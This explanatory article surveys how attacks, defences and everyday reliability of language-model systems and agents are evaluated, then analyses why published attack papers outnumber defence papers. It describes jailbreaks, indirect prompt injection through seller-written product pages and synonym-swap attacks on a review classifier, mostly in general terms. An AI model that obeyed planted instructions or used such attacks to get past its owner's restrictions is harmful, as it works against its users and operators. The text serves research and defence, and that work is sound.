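# Evaluating defences and user-facing reliability in neural text systems, and why research on attacks predominates

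## What attack, defence and user-side studies measure

A neural text system is a program that uses a neural network to read or write human language. The simplest are classifiers, which label a text, such as "positive" for a film review or "spam" for an email. The most elaborate are agents, which are language models that look things up, operate other software and carry out tasks with many steps. Researchers test these systems by attacking them, measuring defences against those attacks, and measuring how reliably the systems work for ordinary users. They have published far more papers on attacks than on defences.

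Suppose an online shop's help page has a language-model assistant that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and pays small refunds. The shop's owner would want to know whether someone can make it fail (for instance, by getting a refund on goods they kept), whether a protection stops the people who try, and whether the assistant works for an ordinary customer whose parcel is late. Each question needs its own measurement, because the test messages differ and so does what counts as a good result.

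### Making the assistant fail

An attack study is research whose main contribution is to find, show or improve a way to make a model fail. It usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. If testers try 200 times to get an undue refund from the shop's assistant and succeed 30 times, the rate is 15%.

Whether a 15% success rate is bad depends on which attacker the testers were imitating. A threat model describes an attacker's aims, knowledge, abilities and resources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four aims for attacks on generative systems: disrupting the service for others, making the system work against its purpose, obtaining private information, and getting round the owner's restrictions on use. It also sorts attackers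 by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. The shop's most likely attacker is a person with an ordinary account who wants money, doesn't know how the assistant works, can only send chat messages, and gives up after an evening. A 15% success rate would be alarming if the testers were imitating that person, but might be a good result if they were imitating a white-box attacker with weeks to work.

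Published threat models can be quite short. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their attacker wanted the opposite label, knew nothing of the model's design or training data, and could only submit texts and read back the label and the model's confidence. The attack was limited to 20 rounds of search and could change at most a fifth of the text. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", along with two milder swaps, changed the label of one scathing review from negative to positive.

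Each of those swaps is a perturbation, meaning a change (such as a typo, synonym or paraphrase) that a tester makes to an input to see whether the output changes. The test is fair only if the right answer stays the same. To check this, Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment, even though the classifier's output had changed.

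Two further kinds of attack are specific to language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as another customer's home address. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the model reads, intended to make the model act against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that the user types in directly. They attribute the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and reading material through the same channel. An assistant that reads product pages written by outside sellers is exposed to this attack, which may well harm an honest customer.

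### Protecting it

Defence-side evaluation measures how well a protection works, including what it costs. The protections differ a good deal in where they act.

Adversarial training adds attacking inputs, with their correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. What the model learns may not carry over to new attacks. In a preliminary experiment, Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of their altered reviews to the training set and retrained the classifier from scratch. It then labelled nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no harder to fool on reviews it had not seen.

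Added instructions are text that the operator puts before or around an incoming message. An operator might, for example, tell the model to treat the contents of a product page as information and never as orders. These instructions are easy to add and don't change the model, but they work only if the model follows them, which attackers try to prevent.

A guardrail is a component outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Spelling checkers played a similar role for classifiers. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that spelling checkers easily detect attacks that alter single characters. A language model's guardrail has a harder task because it must distinguish dishonest requests from honest ones in free text, and it will sometimes block honest ones. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate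 inputs that a defence wrongly treats as attacks. If a guardrail blocks 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages, its false positive rate is 1%.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes the output. In randomized smoothing, for example, the system gives the most frequent answer when random noise is added to the input, and a theorem guarantees that answer against every change up to a certain size. The guarantee typically covers only some of the test inputs. It also requires a stated set of perturbations, which is feasible for the permitted synonyms of each word in a film review but not for everything a customer might type into a chat window. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see little hope of building defences for language models on principled foundations, because neither the harm nor the range of possible attacks has a formal definition.

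Developers can limit what the system may do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool the model. The shop could cap refunds at £20, send larger ones to a member of staff, and give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records. These limits reduce the damage a fooled model can do but don't make it harder to fool, so an attack success rate that counts only what the model writes would not reflect the improvement.

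A defence's value depends on more than the attacks it stops. As Rando and colleagues point out, a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge defences on security (what they prevent), utility (how they affect legitimate work) and efficiency (how much delay and computing they add). They also insist on measuring improvement over the bare model, because current models refuse many harmful requests without extra protection. If the shop's assistant resists 85 attacks in 100 by itself and 90 with a guardrail in front of it, the guardrail's contribution is the additional five.

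### Serving people who attack nothing

User-side evaluation measures how dependably a system serves people who are not attacking it. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the typical failures in customer service are wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstandings of what the customer wants. Some of these failures lead to legal disputes. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) discuss the Moffatt case, which raised the question of whether a company is responsible for misleading statements its chatbot made to a customer.

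Current agents are not yet dependable at customer-management tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 of these tasks, with a language model playing the customer. The set includes routine work and some adversarial requests. A task counted as a success only if it passed every check. Depending on the task, the checks covered the agent's actions, their order, its reply and the state of the records afterwards. Success rates ranged from 64% for the weakest systems to 84% for the best. Customer support was the hardest area, at 56% on average, and all sixteen systems did worse there than they did overall.

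In one recorded failure, the agent took the right actions in the right order and gave a correct reply, but it processed a $15.50 checkout twice, leaving the customer's loyalty balance at 310 instead of 155. Almost any reader of the conversation would have missed the error, and only the check on the records revealed it.

The same experiment shows that an assistant can be safe without being useful. Some tasks listed actions the agent must not take, such as altering a record it had no authority to change. On those tasks, the systems avoided every forbidden action in 91% of trials and completed the whole task in 67%. In roughly one trial in four, then, the agent did nothing forbidden but still failed the task, and a test that checked only for violations would have counted those trials as passes.

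*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customers who are not trying to cheat, so a guardrail would have nothing to block. The researchers built 2,500 scenarios from real complaints customers had posted to companies on X, and had a simulated customer reveal the details gradually in response to the agent's replies. The agents often offered compensation before they had found out what had gone wrong. They did substantially better when given the customer's full story at the outset, so a large part of their difficulty was in asking the right questions.

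### The worst case and the average case

Attack studies and user-side studies use different test messages because their testers want to know different things. An attack study tests whether any input makes the system fail (the worst case), while a user-side study mostly measures how often the system fails on ordinary input (the average case). *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) fits both into one procedure. The tester takes a request, collects variants that differ in some realistic way, such as spelling or grammar, and scores the system on each. The tester records the mean score over the variants for the average-case result, or the lowest score for the worst-case result, and then averages the recorded scores over all the requests.

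The two results can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose the shop tests two assistants on ten refund requests, each in twenty wordings, for a total of 200 messages. Assistant A handles nineteen of the twenty wordings of each request correctly. Assistant B handles every wording of eight requests correctly and gets every wording of the other two wrong.

| | Correct over all 200 messages | Requests correct in every wording |
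|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 190 (95%) | 0 of 10 |
| Assistant B | 160 (80%) | 8 of 10 |

An honest customer words a request once. If all the wordings are equally common, A fails one customer in twenty and B fails one in five. An attacker can try all twenty wordings, and so can make A fail on every request but B on only two. The gap between A's average and its worst case widens if the wordings it fails on are rare. If only one customer in 10,000 used them, A's average would rise to 99.99%, but its worst case would still be zero.

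The film-review classifier was a system of A's kind. It labelled 90% of ordinary test reviews correctly, close to the best results then available. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews it had got right, and it still labelled 3% of those correctly after the attack. If an attacker had been able to alter every review first, the classifier would therefore have labelled a little under 3% of all reviews correctly. Which figure matters depends on the use, so neither is the classifier's true quality. A film site that wants to summarise last month's reviews needs the 90% figure, while one whose reviewers have a motive to deceive it should worry about the 3%.

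Worst-case performance is also harder to establish than average performance. One failing input proves that a system can fail, but a search that finds none is inconclusive, because a different search or a larger budget might find one. Only a certified defence can prove that no failing input exists, and the proof covers only a stated set of inputs. A few thousand messages give a good estimate of average performance, provided they resemble what customers really send. Tan and colleagues recommend scoring the average and worst cases with the same metric and limiting the difference between them. For the invented assistants, that difference is 95 percentage points for A and zero for B.

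### From word substitutions to agents

Researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004, but work on neural text systems took shape later. From about 2017 to 2022, attacks usually made small changes to characters, words or sentences to fool a classifier. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted that nearly all the papers they had collected were about attacks. They defined a robust model as one whose output stays the same when its input changes slightly. That definition fits general-purpose language models less well. An attacker targeting a classifier must stay close to the original text, because if a negative review is changed so much that it really is positive, the classifier is right to change its label. In a jailbreak, the attacker can write anything, because, as Rando and colleagues explain, a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input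 was. Someone must also judge whether the answer is harmful, whereas with a classifier it was enough to compare two labels. Jailbreaks and prompt injection became the main subjects, at first against chat models that could only reply. Most recently, as Mia and colleagues describe, research has moved to agents that plan, keep a memory and use tools. An attack on an agent can cause an unsafe action even when the final reply looks harmless.

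## How many attack and defence papers there are

Attack papers modestly outnumber defence papers in AI security as a whole, though the margin depends a good deal on which papers are counted. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted papers in detail across text, images, speech and privacy, and blames the imbalance on researchers' incentives.

### Zhang's count

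Zhang labelled the works cited in 16 systematization papers, reviews that organise existing research on a fairly mature topic, by their main contribution. A work counted as an attack if it mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness. It counted as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected, reduced or certified against such exploitation. Zhang labelled works that did both by whichever part was dominant. Zhang put surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant side in a third category, "Other", and left it out of the analysis.

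After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Attack papers made up 55% of the labelled papers.

About a quarter of the papers (279 of 1,162) come from security venues, but these venues account for 99 of the surplus of 126 attack papers. They published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers (2.10 to 1), while AI venues published 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers (1.12 to 1). Subtracting both from the totals leaves 123 attack and 131 defence papers for preprints and other venues.

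All four leading security conferences have more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS up to 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. Four of the main AI conferences have fewer, with 0.95 attack papers for each defence paper at ICLR, 0.84 at ICML, 0.82 at NeurIPS and 0.71 at AAAI. Computer-vision conferences, which Zhang also classes as AI venues, have far higher ratios of 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, 10 to 1 at ICCV and 17 to 1 at ECCV. The last two ratios are so high and so round that they are probably based on very few defence papers.

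Until about 2015, attack and defence papers appeared in similar, small numbers. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers in 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrows after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading this as a change in the field, because reviews take time to write and publish and so miss recent work. Much of the research on jailbreaks and agents dates from those years, so the count is probably least complete for the systems people now use most.

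Zhang then counted the attack and defence papers that each of a further set of surveys cited on its own topic. The mean ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.15 to 1 across the 15 surveys for which Zhang calculated one, and individual ratios ranged from 0.31 to 5.13. Zhang reports 21 surveys, but the table lists 24, of which 21 have an attack count.

### How firm the ratio is

Zhang's tables give the counts for each review, so anyone can check the sums. The 16 systematization papers contain 787 attack and 563 defence citations, including duplicates, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Removing duplicates lowers the ratio to 1.24 because the reviews overlap more in the attack papers they cite. It removes 143 attack entries (18%) but only 45 defence entries (8%).

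Two reviews shift the total substantially in opposite directions. A review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The table below shows the effect of leaving them out. Every row except the first uses totals that include duplicates, because Zhang's tables don't show which papers the reviews share.

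| Reviews included | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the black-box review | 787 − 172 = 615 | 563 − 5 = 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the certified-robustness review | 787 − 19 = 768 | 563 − 162 = 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 615 − 19 = 596 | 558 − 162 = 396 | 1.51 |

The ratio of attack to defence papers can therefore range from nearly one to one to almost two to one, depending on which review is used. Attack papers still outnumber defence papers in every row.

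Treating each review as one observation avoids giving more weight to reviews with long bibliographies, as a total would. Twelve of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers (Zhang writes eleven, but the table shows twelve), and the median ratio is about 1.8 attack papers per defence paper.

The mean of 2.15 for the other surveys is also flawed, because averaging attack-to-defence ratios gives too much weight to surveys that cite more attacks than defences. If one survey cites four attacks for every defence and another cites four defences for every attack, their ratios are 4 and 0.25. The mean is 2.125, as if attacks were about twice as common. The geometric mean treats the two directions equally. For two ratios it is the square root of their product, here √(4 × 0.25) = 1, and for 15 ratios it is the fifteenth root. Zhang's 15 survey ratios have a geometric mean of about 1.76.

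The table gives both counts but no ratio for one survey, on machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model), which cites 14 attack and 68 defence papers. Including it lowers the ordinary mean to 2.03 and the geometric mean to 1.54. The median of the survey ratios is 1.81 with or without it, almost the same as the median for the systematization papers. The typical review therefore cites about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper, though the ratio in the field as a whole may differ.

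Many reviews cover subjects that favour either attacks or defences. Zhang points out that the five most attack-heavy systematization papers each concern a particular kind of attack or evasion, and that three of the defence-heavy ones concern a particular kind of protection. The remaining eight cite 355 attack papers and 264 defence papers, or 1.34 to 1. Four of these eight are about specific attacks, such as copying a model from a phone or attacking speech recognition. The other four have broader subjects and cite 196 attack papers and 176 defence papers, or 1.11 to 1. Part of the imbalance may therefore come from the choice of review topics, though four reviews are too few to be sure.

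The labels are also a matter of judgement. One of the 16 reviews covers anti-facial-recognition technology, which people use to avoid being identified by a camera. Zhang labelled these techniques as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, although a protester who uses them would call them defences. Swapping the labels for that review (48 attack papers and 13 defence papers) would change the overall count to 752 attack papers and 598 defence papers, and lower the ratio from 1.40 to 1.26. Zhang doesn't report how many people labelled the papers or how often they agreed.

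Papers that measure how well defences work fit the categories especially badly. A benchmark that compares ten guardrails goes into "Other", while a paper that breaks ten published defences would probably count as an attack. The papers Zhang counts as defences mainly propose new protections, so the count doesn't measure how much those protections are tested.

### Counts that don't rely on Zhang's reviews

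Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews may reflect how the reviewers see a field rather than what researchers publish in it. The 1,162 papers are a small part of the whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research publications, lists 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning with an author in China for 2019 to 2024. It puts that at 27% of the world total, which implies a total of about 33,000. A list at Waseda University, compiled by a text classifier, has 226 preprints on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) for August 2026 alone. Neither source separates attacks from defences.

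To find defences for its benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) used a classifier to pick out just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples, then a language model to narrow these to 1,652 that might concern defending against them. Nobody labelled the other 8,000 or so, which could include surveys, theory, applications and false matches as well as attacks, so these counts don't give a ratio of attack papers to defence papers.

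Counts of conference papers give a better comparison. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) identified more than 400 papers on attacks and defences from three years of six leading vision and machine-learning venues. Defence was the main subject of about 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues and 40% of those at vision venues. This supports Zhang's finding that vision conferences lean towards attacks and machine-learning conferences towards defences.

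The ratios differ in size, however. Even if all the other vision papers that Akhtar and colleagues found were attacks, the ratio of attacks to defences would be 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Zhang's lowest ratio for a vision conference is 4.64 to 1. The two counts cover different years and topics, so we can't simply use one to correct the other, but the gap is what we would expect if reviews cite attacks more readily than conferences publish them.

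*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts papers on both attack and defence in their own category, whereas Zhang's rule would have assigned each one to a single side or discarded it. The review covers more than 80 papers on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. About 54% deal with attacks only, 35% with defences only and 11% with both. The ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.41 to 1 if the mixed papers count on both sides (65% to 46%), and 1.54 to 1 if they are left out.

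### Text systems and agents

Nobody seems to have counted attack and defence papers across natural-language processing, but reviewers have described the balance in words. In 2019, Wang and colleagues described their own collection of papers as weighted towards attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes an earlier review as largely about attack strategies, with little on defence. Goyal and colleagues made the same complaint about four earlier surveys and wrote theirs on defences alone. These remarks agree, but they concern what reviewers chose to cover, and an author introducing a new survey has a reason to stress what the old ones lacked.

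For language models, Zhang's data include four surveys:

| Survey's subject and year | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attacks and defences, 2024 | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Safeguarding language models, 2025 | 37 | 17 | 2.18 |
| Jailbreaking of leading chatbots, 2026 | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak attacks, defences and evaluation, 2026 | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |

Together they cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, a ratio of 1.81 to 1, counting any duplicates. The two surveys from 2026 cover almost the same subject, including both attacks and defences, yet one cites more defences than attacks and the other cites five times as many attacks as defences. A difference that large must come mainly from how their authors searched for and selected papers, so no single survey is a reliable guide to the literature on jailbreaks.

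Two of the 16 systematization papers also concern language models. The one on membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data) cites 43 attack papers and 8 defence papers. The other, on jailbreak guardrails, cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers. Adding their counts to those of the four surveys gives 234 attack papers and 152 defence papers, a ratio of 1.54 to 1, which is about the best estimate for text that Zhang's figures allow.

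Attacks may not outnumber defences in research on agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and other documents on agent security from 2023 to October 2025. It identifies 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods, or 0.85 attacks per defence. The other 17 works deal with both sides or are case studies without a new method.

Their search terms may have raised the count of defence papers. They searched for general phrases such as "agent security" and names of attacks such as "prompt injection", but also for standard computer security protections, including isolation and access control. They also left out work on models that don't act as agents, which excludes much of the jailbreak literature. Even so, their count is the one that best reflects the systems now in use, and it does not support the idea that papers on attacking agents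 far outnumber papers on defending them.

Counting techniques instead of papers lowers the ratio further. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another review of agent security, lists 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, or 0.63 attacks per safeguard. One paper can describe a dozen safeguards, and a safeguard can be as simple as asking a person to approve a payment, so there can be many safeguards but little research on whether they work.

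### Studies of ordinary use

None of these counts covers user-side studies. A test of whether an agent can update a customer's record correctly concerns neither an attack nor a protection, so the only one of Zhang's labels that fits it is "Other". There seems to be no count that compares the number of user-side studies with the numbers of attack and defence papers.

The nearest substitute is a study of what leading institutions publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to help identify 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. It also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucinations (false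 statements that a model presents as fact). Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. Four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering practices, which include the work that guardrails do.

Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, based on their titles and abstracts. The models classified only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with what happens after release, meaning that the papers used real-world usage data, user studies or live monitoring. The range is wide because many papers were hard to classify.

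These figures suggest that research on systems in use is scarce, but they don't measure user-side evaluation directly. The search for misinformation included "spam" and "phishing", so some of the matching papers are probably about attackers. The figures may also miss some user-side evaluations, such as Banerjee and colleagues' test with simulated customers, which uses no data from real users and could count as pre-release research.

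## Why attacks are easier to publish than defences

Part of the reason is logical. The author of an attack paper claims that some input breaks a system, while the author of a defence paper claims that no attacker within a threat model can break it. Let X be the set of all inputs that the threat model allows, and let F(x) mean that input x makes the system fail. The two claims are then:

- Attack: ∃x ∈ X such that F(x). At least one permitted input makes the system fail.
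- Defence: ∀x ∈ X, not F(x). No permitted input makes the system fail.

For a given protected system, the attack claim is that some input makes it fail, and the defence claim is that no input does. A single failing input therefore proves the attack claim and refutes the defence claim, while an input that causes no failure settles neither.

X is usually far too large to search. Suppose the online shop's customers could send only ten-word messages made from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. There would be 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible messages, and a tester who sent a million a second for a year would try only about 3 × 10¹³ of them. If the tester instead chose 3,000 messages at random and all of them passed, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 possible messages causes a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But an attacker needs only one message that causes a failure, and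 there could still be nearly 10²⁷ of them.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) gave an early version of this argument, mostly about image classifiers, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* They wrote that a defended model has to give good outputs for every possible input, but models work well on only a small fraction of the inputs they might encounter. Theorists also lacked the tools to describe the solutions to the attacker's optimisation problem, so they could not prove that a defence ruled those solutions out. Cryptographers, by contrast, can guarantee under reasonable assumptions that an attacker will be unable to decrypt a message. A universal claim is therefore not hopeless, but it needs a proof, and among neural text systems only those with certified defences have one.

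Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, extends the point to computer security in general. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, and even a formal proof rests on assumptions about what attackers can do. Herley adds that warnings are also hard to refute. For example, Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password safe nor refutes the claim that an attacker will guess it one day. A successful laboratory attack likewise shows that a failure can happen, but not whether anyone will ever cause it in practice.

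Few papers make either claim in its pure form. Defence authors often report a result that an experiment can establish, such as a fall in the attack success rate from 40% to 5% on a fixed set of attacks. No single example can prove the broader claims that attack authors often make, such as that their method beats all earlier ones. Attack papers have a logical advantage only in showing that a system can fail.

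### Novelty and standards of proof

Zhang counted papers but did not measure why attacks outnumber defences. Zhang argues for six causes, with more evidence for some than for others. They concern novelty, standards of evaluation, publication, the arms race between attackers and defenders, cost, and the defences that companies keep private.

An attack paper can be new because its method is new or because it applies a known method to a new target, and every newly released language model is a new target. Zhang points to the boom in membership inference, for which *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2024) found at least ten new methods from 2024 alone. That shows how quickly researchers can produce attacks. Showing that reviewers ask for less novelty in attack papers would require comparing the acceptance rates of attack and defence submissions,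 and Zhang has no such figures.

Many new attacks also resemble old ones. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows and can do. Only one was designed for an attacker who sees scores for just the few most likely labels, although many commercial services return only those scores.

Zhang argues that an attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across models, datasets and attackers without making the system slower or less useful. Some measured evidence fits this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 72% were about attacks. Most of the defence papers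 assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, which is the hardest case, and defence authors gave more attention to costs than attack authors did. These findings describe authors' choices, which reviewers may or may not have required.

The evidence about reviewers is anecdotal. A post on *Computer Architecture Today* responds to a "Reviewer B" who sees no point in publishing a defence that has a weakness. It argues that no system is secure, so reviewers should ask how much harder a defence makes the attacker's job than the best existing one does. Attack papers meet resistance too. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a reviewer for a leading security conference complains of submissions that explain how the authors attacked a target but not who the attacker is or why the findings would apply elsewhere. In *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022)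 describe security reviewing as relying more on intuition than on repeatable experiments. Such a process could easily favour attacks, but their description doesn't show that it does.

### Weak controls in attack papers

There is better evidence that attack papers with serious flaws get published. To test a membership-inference attack, researchers need some texts that the model was trained on and some that it wasn't. Developers rarely disclose which texts they used, so two papers at leading conferences in 2024 treated older texts as training examples and texts from after the model's release or training cut-off as unseen. Many researchers followed them.

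Meeus and colleagues checked this method with a classifier that counts words and does not use the language model. Its score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen other text, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. On one widely used set of Wikipedia excerpts, the word counter scored 0.99, while the published attack had scored 0.74. The word counter's most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. A classifier could do well by telling old text from new, so a high score was not evidence that an attack could detect training data. At least ten later methods used data gathered this way, and Meeus's own earlier attack had the same flaw. When Meeus and colleagues tested nine attacks, five of them recent, on randomly split texts, none did significantly better than chance.

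The mistake could go unnoticed because a claim about membership inference is statistical. If half the test texts were in the training data and half were not, random guessing is right about half the time. One correct answer therefore doesn't show that an attack works, and the controls matter as much as they do for a defence.

Claims that one attack beats another also need controls. Suya and colleagues re-examined a report that a new attack needed fewer queries to the target than an older one. In the original comparison, only the new attack had the help of four stand-in models. With the same help, the older attack needed 117 queries on average, compared with 1,242 for the new one, and succeeded slightly more often.

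Some flaws in attack research understate the threat, although Zhang writes that attack papers routinely use favourable conditions that exaggerate it. Researchers often stop the attacks they compare after the same number of steps, whereas a real attacker would continue for as long as it helped. Suya and colleagues found that one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run long enough.

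Neither review compares attack papers with defence papers, which also contain mistakes. Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness. Overrated defences are probably easier to detect than overrated attacks, because one successful attack exposes the defence, while an attack can stay overrated until someone repeats the comparison with proper controls.

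### Publication and prestige

Zhang also suggests that attacks are easier to present. Attack researchers can describe a trusted system, an assumption behind it and the moment the assumption fails, whereas defence researchers can report only that a method has withstood the attacks tried so far, a result that a later paper may overturn. Zhang supports this indirectly, with a review showing that protecting against one threat can weaken protection against another, which gives defence researchers more to check.

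The differences between conferences are stronger evidence. In Zhang's count, attack papers lead at the main security conferences but trail at several of the main machine-learning ones, whereas they should lead everywhere if logic were the whole explanation. Zhang concludes that the norms of each research community matter. That is plausible, but authors also choose where to submit. Even if reviewers were equally fair at both kinds of conference, authors would tend to send new training methods to machine-learning conferences and attacks to security conferences.

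The arms race is the most speculative of the six causes. Zhang thinks researchers see a defence as a temporary repair but an attack as a discovery about how systems work, which keeps its value after the particular weakness is gone. Nobody seems to have tested this, for example by comparing how long attack and defence papers continue to be cited. The limited evidence suggests that lasting prestige goes to the first attack of its kind. Rando (2025) says in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that researchers still test models with one early automated jailbreak rather than its slightly improved successors.

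An arms race also needs people who attack the defences, and there may be few such people. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, reports co-writing more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than the rest of the research community combined. If that is roughly right, most attack papers are about systems with no special protection, and a typical published defence may never face a determined outside attacker. Carlini attacks systems mainly because it is fun, a motive missing from Zhang's list, and regards each new defence as a puzzle.

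### Cost and unpublished defences

A laboratory can often show that a system is vulnerable, but it takes a company to protect it. Zhang's main example is stealing a neural network by taking physical measurements of the device that runs it. Researchers can do this with fairly accessible equipment, but preventing it may require redesigning the hardware.

The example is real but far from text systems, where some defences take very little work. An operator can add a warning to a model's instructions in a minute. Some attack research, by contrast, is expensive. To study tampering with training data rigorously, researchers would need to train models from scratch, and Rando and colleagues put the cost of a single training run for a large model in the millions of dollars. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, in a contest to evade machine-learning detectors, the third-placed entry took one person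 12 days and the winning entry took two people 42 days. No one has compared the resources needed for a typical attack paper with those needed for a typical defence paper.

Zhang's last proposed cause is that companies keep their defences private while outsiders publish their attacks. Companies have reasons to protect their models but few reasons to explain how. If so, part of the imbalance is an illusion. As evidence, Zhang cites a review whose authors knew of no industry defences against several ways of copying a model. Zhang acknowledges that this doesn't prove there are none, since companies may not have disclosed them.

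Surveys that Apruzzese and colleagues collected suggest that some companies have no defences to disclose. One found that 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models did nothing to protect the models. In another, most of the 28 companies covered did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning. Some companies do publish their defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Willison, 2025) reports on a paper in which the AI company Anthropic described classifiers it had trained to block jailbreaks. A count of papers must miss some defences that companies keep secret, but nobody can say how many.

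### The case against incremental jailbreaks

Rando, the lead author of the position paper on defences for language models, objects to attack papers that add little to earlier work. The first jailbreak studies taught researchers that a model's training to refuse harmful requests was easy to get round. Later ones found new kinds of weakness or ways to automate the search. Since then, Rando argues, academics have treated jailbreaking like ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers long competed for higher scores. A typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable, varies a known method and reports a success rate 5% higher.

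Rando recommends following the example of research on the buffer overflow, a programming error that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory. After an influential early paper on exploiting it, Rando writes, researchers did not publish hundreds more examples, and the work that mattered either found fundamentally different ways to use the error or defended against it. Rando argues that a jailbreak paper should break a system whose makers claim it is robust, reveal an unfamiliar kind of weakness, or examine a new kind of system, such as agents. An article in *Communications of the ACM* similarly argues that attack papers in general should offer insights that hold beyond the system attacked.

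The post doesn't count incremental papers, so its estimate of the size of the problem is Rando's impression as a specialist. The advice also suits researchers better than operators. Rando sees little value in showing that a small variation on a known attack gets past a patch, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. But the online shop owner who has just installed the patch still needs to know whether it works, so someone has to test it even if the result doesn't deserve a paper.

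Rando records three replies from colleagues. One is that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando agrees that researchers find this hard, but thinks the post can still prompt them to reflect. Another is that even small contributions bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but answers that newcomers could learn just as well on problems where their work would matter more.

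The remaining objection is that deployed systems may be getting safer. Rando concedes that they are harder to break in practice, but attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components, which outsiders can't examine properly. Worst-case robustness remains unsolved, and people have broken every system in some way. Rando and colleagues likewise think there may be progress in reducing average-case failures, but see hardly any in worst-case security.

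The colleagues' reply is stronger than Rando acknowledges in the shop owner's case. The most likely attacker will give up after an evening, so a system that takes a week to break is a real improvement. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise describe the purpose of security as increasing the resources an attack requires. The reply is much weaker where a single successful attack would be disastrous, because a determined attacker will keep trying for a week.

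### Whether the imbalance is a fault

Zhang complains that researchers get too little reward for work on defences, though there are serious arguments against this claim. Zhang doesn't argue that there should be fewer attack papers, or equal numbers of attack and defence papers.

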